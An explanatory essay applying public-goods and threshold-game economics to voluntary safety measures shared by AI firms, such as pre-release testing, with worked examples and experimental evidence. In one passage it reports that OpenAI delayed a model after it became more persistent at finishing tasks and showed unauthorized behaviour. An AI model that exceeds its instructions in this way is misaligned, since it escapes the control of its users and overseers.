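# Participation thresholds and free-riding in voluntary safety measures shared by AI firms

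## Why AI firms may leave shared safety work to one another

AI firms can take safety measures that protect their competitors as well as themselves. If one firm makes sure before release that its new model will not help people break into hospital computers, its rivals also face a lower risk of an incident that would turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry. If no law requires such a measure, each firm decides whether to pay for it, and each may prefer that the others pay. Economists have modeled this situation, mostly for other groups, such as countries that share a climate. Their models help explain when members of a group contribute anyway, how many must join before joining is worthwhile, and which rules change these outcomes.

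On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that catch attempts to use a model for harm, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate delay. Anthropic also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

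Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's models costly, which may be because the company relies on new models for most of its revenue. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. Anthropic would bear that loss, while other firms would share the benefit of its precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, argues that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry, and that avoiding an AI counterpart to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, would preserve public trust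 for every firm in it.

A firm that holds a model back for outside testing is in the same position. In pre-deployment testing, evaluators look for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards in a model before its release. They usually work for an outside body, such as a government institute. The testing takes weeks, and a bad result can add weeks of repairs.

A voluntary pledge is a firm's public promise to do something the law does not require. The firm can usually withdraw it, and the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the firm's reputation. Some pledges make sense for one firm alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. The essay's next step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, requires the other firms to take part.

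### Public goods and free-riding

A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help provide it. One member's use leaves no less for the rest, and nobody can shut a member out. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Voluntary provision means supplying the good through contributions that nobody is forced to make.

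*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies these ideas to AI. It argues that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits. The report also recognizes that some things connected with safety are not public goods. Computing power and specialist staff are ordinary private resources. A firm can keep a testing tool secret, or a group can reserve it for members, which makes it what economists call a club good. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives its owner a reason not to share it. It is much harder to exclude anyone from the benefit of a lower risk of disaster.

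A small example shows why firms may not do shared safety work voluntarily. Six identical firms are each about to release a strong model. Each can send its model for outside testing and wait for the result, at a cost of c = 4 units of profit. Each firm that does so makes an industry-wide disaster slightly less likely, which is worth b = 1 to each of the n = 6 firms, including itself.

Suppose that m of the other five firms test. A firm that joins them receives (m + 1)b − c, and a firm that stays out receives mb. Joining therefore changes a firm's profit by b − c, a loss of 3, however many of the others test.

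| Other firms that test | Profit if the firm tests | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

No firm tests, so all six earn nothing. If all six had tested, each would have earned nb − c = 2. The same problem arises whenever c is larger than b but smaller than nb. Economists call this the linear case because each additional participant adds the same amount.

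Many people in the industry describe their position this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development. The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is the two-player version of the game above.

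The example assumes that the firms are identical, know all the numbers and choose once, at the same time. It also assumes that the cost of testing is fixed, which is the most doubtful assumption for AI firms. Much of that cost comes from losing customers to rivals that don't wait, so it should fall when all six firms wait together. This makes the joint outcome more attractive than the table suggests, but also makes cheating more attractive, since the only firm to release early can take customers from the other five.

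### The part of the benefit that a firm keeps

A firm that tests its model also finds faults that would have annoyed its own customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list the usual private rewards of care: a better reputation, buyers who pay more for a safer product, and fewer lawsuits and burdensome rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models such rewards formally. In it, a provider sells access to its AI model to competing businesses, unsafe behaviour costs those businesses money, and both sides invest in safety to raise their profits. The businesses are also willing to pay the provider for extra safety training.

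Recruitment is another private benefit of safety work. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates cited it as their reason for turning them down. He also describes a public benefit, which is that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them.

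Firms can free-ride only on the public benefits of safety work: fewer accidents that hurt everyone, published test methods, and trust in the industry. In the example of the six firms, the cost of 4 can be the net cost after private rewards. Testing might cost a firm 6 and bring it 2 through better sales and fewer faults. If the private reward were above 5, that reward plus the firm's own share of the public benefit would exceed the cost of testing, and all six firms would test without a pledge.

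Nobody has measured where real firms stand on that scale, and the evidence is mixed. Customers can reward only the safety they can see, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge a complex AI system. Many victims of a failure would not be customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward safe systems, but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety work.

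Customers notice when safeguards get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic meanwhile promised users of its new models 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. That reduction could come from more accurate filters or from weaker ones. Either way, Anthropic could use it as a selling point, whereas it is hard to advertise accidents that were prevented.

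Yet firms have held models back on their own, which the linear example does not predict. Anthropic's pause is one case, and OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is another. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem for the firm's own customers, so much of the benefit of the delay may have gone to OpenAI itself. Political pressure may also have contributed, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Or the people in charge may simply have cared about the harm. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to study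 a worst case, and they do not find the assumption plausible.

This restraint also had limits. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay.

How much a firm loses by being late is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage for the firm that moves first, but conceded that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Anthropic's revenue figures show that customers pay for new models, but not that they stay with whichever firm was first. Yeni Şafak reported that none of the three leading American sellers had kept the lead for long. If a firm loses little by being a few weeks late, c is small and the trap may not exist.

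### How separate efforts add up

In the linear case, safety is the sum of what the firms do. Other public goods work differently, and *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) lists how contributions combine as one of four properties that shape the supply of such goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compares three rules, under which the outcome depends on the sum of all efforts, only the weakest effort, or only the best one.

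*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that some training data makes AI systems safer and that developers have an incentive to let others produce that data. If firms shared it, the pool would be the sum of their contributions, so a missing contribution would make the pool smaller without ruining it.

When a single failure can undo everyone's precautions, overall safety depends on the weakest effort, just as a dyke protects a town only up to its lowest point. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of unsafe AI development, which can create risks for everyone wherever it happens. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that other firms may not adopt comparable safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach may not fully mitigate.

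Firms have less incentive to free-ride on a safety measure that works only if all of them take part. Suppose that testing costs each of six firms 4, and that each receives a benefit of 6 if all of them test but nothing if even one does not. If all six test, each gains 6 − 4 = 2. A firm that drops out saves 4 but loses the benefit and ends with 0, so it stays. But a firm that expects even one other to skip the test will skip it too, because its spending would bring no benefit. Confidence that the others will test therefore matters more to the firms than protection against free-riders.

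This result depends on how likely one careless firm is to cause the disaster. If the chance is one in two, a firm that skips the test while five others take it can expect half of 6, which is 3, with no testing cost to subtract. That is more than the 2 it would get by testing. Skipping the test becomes the worse choice only when the chance of disaster rises above two in three. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the industry's situation a classic free-rider problem even though one developer's carelessness could ruin all of them, and that description fits when the probability is below two in three. No one knows the probability for AI firms.

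When one success serves everybody, only the best effort matters. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of breakthroughs in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as intended. Suppose a new method costs 4 to develop and is worth 5 to each firm once published. Any of the six firms would gain 1 by developing it alone but 5 if a rival did, so each has a reason to wait. The wait may be short if one firm has far more at stake than the rest. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and interest to provide a public good whatever others do. They are referring to powerful states, but a leading AI company might also qualify.

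Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the three rules in laboratory games in which players moved in turn. As theory predicts, free-riding was least common when the weakest effort determined the outcome and most common when the best effort did. They also observe that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory implies, so the zero in the table's first row is probably too pessimistic for people. The experiments cannot show whether it is also too pessimistic for companies that answer to shareholders.

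Sandler (2023) lists several further rules in a presentation for the United Nations, including the threshold. A threshold public good, also called a step-level good, is provided in full once contributions reach a set level and not at all below it. For example, legislators might let the six firms regulate themselves if at least four send their models for testing, but write a strict law if only three do. The first three participants would then achieve nothing by themselves, a fifth would add nothing, and a firm that expects exactly three others to join could secure the whole benefit by joining too.

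## How many must join: the threshold game

The standard model of a threshold public good comes from *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984). In this model, n firms decide simultaneously whether to pay a fixed cost c. If the number that pay reaches the participation threshold k, all n firms receive a benefit of 1, including those that paid nothing; otherwise, none do. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied the game with and without refunds. The version without refunds suits testing better, since a firm cannot get back the weeks it spent waiting for a result.

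In the lawmakers example, n = 6 and k = 4. Suppose each firm values avoiding the strict law at five times the cost of testing. With the benefit set to 1, c = 0.2.

| Other firms that pay | Profit if the firm pays | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Paying is the better choice only in the middle row, where the firm is pivotal, meaning its decision determines whether the group reaches the participation threshold.

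An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. Exactly four firms paying is an equilibrium. Each of the four earns 0.8 and would drop to 0 by withdrawing, since only three would remain. Each of the other two earns 1 and would earn 0.8 by joining. Five or six firms paying is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could stop and keep the benefit. Neither is one, two or three firms paying, because they get no benefit and each would save money by stopping.

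When k is above 1, it is also an equilibrium for no firm to join, because a firm that joined alone would lose 0.2 and achieve nothing. If a single firm were enough, a firm that expected no others to join would gain 0.8 by joining, so the group would not get stuck at zero. There is some reason to think k is above 1 for AI safety. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on the danger levels at which companies promise extra safeguards, says that one company's measures are less effective if others do not adopt comparable ones. Anthropic has given investors a similar warning.

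In the linear case, a firm lost by testing whatever the others did, but with a threshold it wants to contribute if it believes its contribution is pivotal. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, separate two remaining difficulties. The first is that the group may settle on nobody contributing, although every firm would be better off if four did. The second is that there are 15 ways to choose four firms out of six, each of them an equilibrium, and every firm would prefer to be one of the two that stay out. They compare this to an email in which a boss asks for exactly two staff members to serve as union representatives. An employee has a reason to volunteer only if exactly one colleague does.

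If the six firms could agree on which four would test, they would not need to enforce the agreement, because each of the four would lose by withdrawing. In the linear case, by contrast, every firm that had promised to test would gain by not testing.

### When nobody knows who will pay

Identical firms that cannot communicate have no way to agree on which four will join. Economists model this by supposing that each firm joins with the same probability p, which gives a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Kalandrakis (2005), in *On Participation Games with Complete Information*, proved that for almost all costs the equilibria of this game survive mild uncertainty about each player's participation cost. The probability p can therefore describe rivals' uncertainty about a firm's costs, and so about its decision, even if no firm chooses at random.

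A firm is willing to leave its decision open only if paying and not paying bring the same expected profit. If it pays, it receives 1 whenever at least k − 1 others pay, and it loses c for certain. If it does not pay, it receives 1 whenever at least k others pay. The two options differ only when exactly k − 1 others pay, so the gain from paying is the probability of that event minus c. Setting this gain to zero gives the equilibrium condition:

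C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k) = c

The left side is the probability that a firm is pivotal. The term p^(k−1) is the chance that a particular set of k − 1 other firms all pay, and (1−p)^(n−k) is the chance that the remaining n − k firms all decline. C(n−1, k−1) counts the ways to choose the k − 1 payers from the n − 1 other firms. In the example it is C(5, 3) = 10, and the condition becomes 10p³(1−p)² = 0.2.

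The probability of being pivotal is zero when p = 0, because one firm cannot reach the participation threshold alone, and zero again when p = 1, because the others reach it without help. In between it rises to a single peak at p = (k−1)/(n−1), which is 0.6 here, and then falls. The peak is 0.346 high. Any cost below that matches the curve at two points, a cost equal to it matches at one, and a higher cost matches nowhere. For c = 0.2 the two solutions are:

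| | Lower solution | Higher solution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each firm pays | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Probability that at least four pay | 14% | 91% |
| Expected profit of each firm | 0.07 | 0.74 |

The lower solution is unlikely to last. If firms become slightly more likely to pay than 0.37, the chance of being pivotal rises above the cost, so paying becomes attractive and p climbs toward 0.80. If they become slightly less likely to pay, p falls to zero.

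Even the higher solution is worse than agreeing on which four firms will pay. On average 4.8 firms pay when four would be enough, yet 9 percent of the time fewer than four pay and they lose their money. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.74, less than the 0.8 that a paying firm earns when four firms have agreed to pay. If the cost is above about 0.346, the only symmetric equilibrium is that nobody pays, although the benefit to each firm may still be more than twice the cost.

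### Larger groups and higher participation thresholds

More potential contributors might seem to make success more likely. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved the opposite for the best symmetric equilibrium when k stays fixed at a number above 1. With k = 4 and c = 0.2, the figures are:

| Firms in the group | Probability that each pays | Probability that at least four pay |
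|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 97% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 76% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | About 55% |

Adding a firm provides one more possible contributor but makes each firm less likely to contribute. Nöldeke and Peña showed that the second effect is always stronger, so each firm's expected profit falls. The probability of success equals that expected profit plus p × c, the average amount a firm spends. Both fall as the group grows, so the probability of success falls too.

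At higher costs, adding a firm can eliminate any chance of success. If c is 0.3, seven firms reach a participation threshold of four about 63 percent of the time, but with eight firms the only symmetric equilibrium is that none join.

The theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits. Nöldeke and Peña point to work on private information in which a larger group can succeed more or less often. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, note that in experiments where one volunteer was enough, success did not decline as groups grew, although theory predicts that it would.

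If k = n, the game becomes the earlier weakest-effort example, in which nobody can free-ride and either all the firms pay or none does. With c = 0.2, a firm should pay if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that all five others will pay.

*On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) argues that a group may do better to require everyone to contribute, even when fewer contributions would be enough. In one example, six players each value the project at 2.8 and pay 1 to contribute. In the best symmetric equilibrium, the project succeeds 71 percent of the time if it needs one contributor, 59 percent if it needs two, never if it needs three or four, 85 percent if it needs five, and always if it needs six, because everyone then contributes. Thresholds in the middle do worst because each player's contribution is least likely to decide whether the project succeeds.

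Bolle's comparison assumes that firms choose the good equilibrium when all must join, and that none drops out by accident. Suppose each of six firms has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word. A measure that needs all six then succeeds only 74 percent of the time, while one that needs four almost always succeeds. A measure that needs every firm also fails if just one does not value it enough to pay for it.

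### Unequal contributions and unequal firms

Firms can also contribute different amounts. Suppose the six firms want to fund a shared testing center that costs 3 and is worth 1 to each of them. Any split that adds up to exactly 3, and in which no firm pays more than 1, is an equilibrium, because a firm that paid less would leave the center unfunded and one that paid more would waste the excess. All six could pay 0.5, or three could pay 0.9 while the others paid 0.1. It is also an equilibrium for all six to pay nothing, since no firm would spend 3 to gain 1. The firms therefore have to agree on how much each will pay, and each has a reason to insist that it cannot afford more.

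A firm's size also affects whether it can free-ride. Suppose lawmakers count market share instead of firms, and hold off if firms with 65 percent of the market test their models. The six firms have shares of 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 percent. No group can reach 65 percent without the largest firm, because the other five have only 60 percent between them. The second-largest can free-ride if the firms with 15 and 10 percent join the largest.

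Bolle calls a player like the largest firm irreplaceable. It cannot free-ride, because there is no benefit unless it joins. If it is so unsure whether the others will join that joining and refusing look equally good, its expected profit is zero, the same as if it refused. But it may be able to bargain for better terms before it joins. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrialized world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States stayed out, and Bolle notes that Russia joined only after long negotiations and heavy discounts.

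A player may refuse to contribute even when the project cannot succeed without it. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, give an example in which a project needs contributions worth 10. Three players hold 2 each and a fourth holds 9, so the fourth is essential. It would receive half of everything contributed, which is 7.5 if all four join and still less than the 9 it would give up. An AI firm with a large lead could likewise lose more by waiting than it would gain from its share of the benefit, even if everyone knew that nothing would work without it.

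Unequal costs also expose a weakness of the mixed equilibrium. If one contributor is enough, the model predicts that players with higher costs relative to their benefits contribute more often. This is because each player must be pivotal with a probability equal to its own cost-benefit ratio, so a low-cost player must rarely be pivotal, which requires the others to contribute often. Bolle and Spiller report that an experiment contradicted this prediction. Bolle finds the more natural order, with low-cost players contributing more often, when two equally important players can both be needed for success.

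### How AI firms differ from the model

The small number of AI firms favors success. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a handful of companies and research labs build the most powerful systems. But AI firms are unequal, and they don't control all the resources that matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. If a safety measure worked only once it covered most of the world's AI computing power, those five probably could not have reached that threshold alone. If it needed only the developers of the strongest models, it might fail if any one of them stayed out. Nobody knows which threshold applies, so it is unclear which firms can free-ride.

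The firms can also talk to each other, so the mixed equilibrium describes them poorly. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported in September 2026 that the three companies had been in talks for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. Talks could let them agree on who contributes, and how much, before anyone commits.

Competition law limits what firms can agree to. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on that theory in September 2026. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object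 to an agreement to do so. An agreement to test models before release need not slow anyone down by much, so it may carry less legal risk. But firms that fear a lawsuit may avoid discussing their plans with each other, and in the threshold game each firm needs to know what the others will do.

Real firms also do not have to decide simultaneously, and one that commits first can make a measure succeed that would otherwise fail. In Bolle's six-player example, a project that needs four contributors never succeeds in a symmetric equilibrium. Once one player has irrevocably contributed, the remaining five need only three more contributors, and in their best symmetric equilibrium the project succeeds about 64 percent of the time. The first player spends 1 for an expected benefit of 1.8. This gives a company such as Anthropic a self-interested reason to admit outside evaluators before its rivals do,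 provided that they believe it will not reverse the decision.

A firm can also benefit from refusing first. If two of the six firms could rule out ever joining, each of the other four would know that the threshold could not be met without it, and so would have a reason to join. But such a refusal is hard to believe, because a firm can always join later.

Firms that interact repeatedly have more options. They could take turns, with a different four of the six paying each round. Each firm would then pay two-thirds of the time and earn an average of 0.87 per round in the example with c = 0.2. They could also make their restraint depend on what rivals did before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that continually choose how fast to develop. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their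 profits.

The firms can sustain mutual restraint when the risk of disaster is high, but not when it is low. At high risk, racing regardless of what the rival does is also no longer an equilibrium. In a middle range, both restraint and racing are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on how it expects its rival to respond, much as in the threshold game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, where safety advances at half the top speed of development, this range runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether restraint would last in a group where some members are not pivotal.

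Finally, the threshold game treats participation as all or nothing, but a firm can sign a pledge and carry out only part of it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government. On public reporting, the average score was 64 percent, with Anthropic at 100 percent and Apple at 14 percent. If lawmakers needed four firms to test thoroughly, more than four might have to sign.

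## What groups do when the threshold is known, and when it is not

The threshold game has several equilibria, so theory alone cannot predict whether four of the six firms would test or none would. Economists have studied this by having people play the game for money. In a typical experiment, each member of a small group receives some cash and decides, without knowing what the others will do, how much to put into a common fund. Everyone receives a bonus if the fund reaches a set amount.

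Groups in threshold public goods experiments reach the threshold about half the time. *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) puts the usual success rate at 40 to 60 percent, even among practiced players. Rates vary much more between individual experiments. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) reports a range of 10 to 82 percent across those reviewed in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000).

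Some of this variation comes from the stakes, which Croson and Marks measure by the step return. This is the good's total value to the group divided by the cost of reaching the threshold:

step return = (number of players × value to each) / threshold cost

The shared testing center, which costs 3 and is worth 1 to each of six firms, has a step return of 6/3 = 2. In the lawmakers example, four firms must each pay 0.2, so the step return is 6/0.8 = 7.5. Croson and Marks compared games with low, medium and high step returns and found that players contributed more when the return was higher. Groups also reached the threshold more often, but only four groups played each version, as Feige (2016) notes in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*. Feige also describes an experiment in which a higher step return came with a higher threshold, and players gave more but reached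 the threshold less often.

The evidence on group size only partly fits the theory. Nöldeke and Peña proved that larger groups are less likely to succeed if the threshold stays fixed. But in one experiment that Feige reviews, groups of seven reached a fixed threshold more often than groups of five. In another, where every member had to contribute, success became rarer as groups grew from two players to fifteen.

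Players could avoid much of this trouble by splitting the cost equally. Yet in an experiment that Alberti and Cartwright cite, the groups' success rate stayed below 60 percent even when the experimenters recommended an equal split. Once players had some practice, groups in Alberti and Cartwright's own experiment did better under a rule that provided the good only if everyone proposed the same division of the cost.

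### When adding a threshold does harm

Some public goods don't need a threshold. A charity could open a library of any size, but it might announce that it will build nothing unless donations reach a minimum, hoping that donors will then give more. Rauchdobler and colleagues tested this idea with 210 students in Innsbruck, who played in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and every point contributed paid half a point to each member of the group. In some versions these payments came only if the group's contributions reached 21, 39 or 57 points. Players made one decision for each threshold and learned the results only at the end. When they could not get their contributions back after a failure, the averages were:

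| Threshold | Equal share needed | Average contribution | Groups that succeeded | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.4 | – | 23.2 |
| 21 | 7 | 8.3 | 75% | 23.0 |
| 39 | 13 | 12.4 | 58% | 20.3 |
| 57 | 19 | 14.5 | 17% | 7.9 |

Players gave more when the threshold was higher, but still too little to reach it. They also overestimated how much the others would give. Without a threshold, even a small total paid everyone something, but a total just below the threshold paid nothing. Full refunds removed the harm the thresholds caused but did not make them useful.

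Rauchdobler and colleagues had expected a vote to help, because a player who sees that the others voted for a threshold has some reason to trust them. Each additional yes vote raised a player's contribution by 1.8 points on average, which was too little to improve the groups' payoffs.

Thresholds have worked better when players could learn. Feige describes an experiment with repeated rounds in which the groups that settled on reaching the threshold consistently gave more than groups with no threshold. The Innsbruck players had no chance to learn, and their success rates resembled those from the first round of that experiment. Their step return was also only 1.5. The two results are therefore compatible. A threshold gives people a reason to contribute, but they may need several attempts or a conversation to coordinate.

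Whether the Innsbruck result applies to AI firms depends on where their threshold comes from. If lawmakers will act unless four firms test their models, the threshold exists regardless of what the firms agree to. But if each tested model makes the industry a little safer, a pledge that takes effect only with four signatories could lose the benefit of testing by three firms when no fourth signs.

### Preventing a shared loss

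Most of these experiments offer a gain, whereas shared safety work is meant to prevent a loss. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game for this case in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose all of it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

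When the risk is 90 percent, contributing is worthwhile if the others do. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20, while a player in a group that pays nothing can expect to keep only €4. But only about half the groups reached the target at that risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment. Across all three risk levels, most groups failed.

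Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added unequal wealth and non-binding pledges to the game. The 240 students played in groups of six with a 50 percent risk of loss. A computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began choosing their own payments, the first three had €28 each and the others had €40. In half of the groups, players announced twice during the game how much they intended to pay.

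| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each version, some of these differences may be due to chance. If pledges had no effect, an increase at least as large as the one from two to six would occur about one time in twelve. The incentive to cooperate was also weak. In the equal groups, a player ended with €20 if everyone paid €2 a round, but could expect €17 if nobody paid anything after the opening rounds.

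Among groups with unequal wealth, rich players paid more from the start in the groups that succeeded, averaging €3.17 in the first round of free choice, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each paid about €20. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should pay more, 90 percent of the poor players agreed, compared with 62 percent of the rich. Early generosity may have encouraged the other players, or the successful groups may have contained more cooperative people. If the first explanation is right, a leading AI company could make a shared measure more likely to succeed by accepting a larger share of the cost early.

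Other experiments show that inequality can make groups less likely to succeed. Feige cites one without refunds in which 78 percent of equal groups succeeded, compared with 55 percent of groups with unequal wealth and 53 percent of groups whose members valued the good differently. In experiments with refunds, the effect was small or inconsistent.

The value of communication depends on what people can say. In a 1983 experiment that Feige describes, groups almost always succeeded when players discussed their choices face to face, compared with 61 to 73 percent of the time without discussion. Simple messages help less. *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) studied groups of three that needed two contributors, where players could first send a yes-or-no message. Players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic about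 the ones they sent. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that, in a variant of the collective-risk game, communication improved results by helping cooperative players persevere, while committed free-riders ignored it.

### Why an uncertain threshold changes the incentive

In all these games the players knew the target, so a player who expected the others to fall just short could be sure that their own contribution would decide the outcome. Suppose instead that the lawmakers have not said how many firms must test. The firms think there is a 50 percent chance that the number is four, and a 25 percent chance each that it is three or five. If three firms are testing, a fourth firm's test has only a 50 percent chance of being decisive.

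McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, added this kind of uncertainty to Palfrey and Rosenthal's model. As before, a firm joins only if it is likely enough to be pivotal to justify the cost. With the benefit to each firm again set to 1, the best equilibria for the six firms are:

| Cost c | Firms that test if the number is known to be four | Firms that test if it may be three, four or five | Chance of success under uncertainty |
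|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

When testing costs 0.2, uncertainty leads a fifth firm to test, because a 25 percent chance of being decisive is worth more than the cost. When testing costs 0.6, no firm tests, because none can be more than 50 percent likely to be decisive, even though five firms testing would spend 3 in total to secure a benefit worth 6 to the group. McBride proved that, for a large class of probability distributions, a little more uncertainty raises participation when the good is valuable enough relative to its cost and lowers it otherwise.

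McBride's experiment supported this prediction only moderately. Players contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal, but they did not follow the model's exact rule. Three of the earlier experiments that McBride reviews found lower contributions when the threshold was more uncertain, and a fourth found that uncertainty could raise contributions if the average threshold was low.

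Wide uncertainty about the threshold can leave no firm with an incentive to test. Suppose the firms think the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to six. Each test then has a one-in-six chance of being decisive, regardless of how many other firms test, so each adds the same expected benefit, as in the linear case. A test costs the firm 0.2 and brings it an expected benefit of only 0.17, so no firm tests, although each test would be worth 1 to the six firms together.

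### Uncertain damage and uncertain thresholds

Barrett (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, arguing that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold and have much to gain. Uncertainty about the damage should make no difference, but uncertainty about the threshold should usually make cooperation collapse.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

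When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player contributed far less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, with the average still €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought only 77 on average, and none avoided the loss. These players pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, an average of 15.8 chips against 14.7, but bought only about half of what they had pledged. In questionnaires, they said they had made their proposals to get others to contribute.

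Groups that knew the threshold seem to have done much better than groups in the collective-risk games, probably because the players had more to gain and could communicate. If everyone bought 15 chips, each player ended up €16.50 better off than if nobody bought any. The equivalent gain in Tavoni and colleagues' game was €3.

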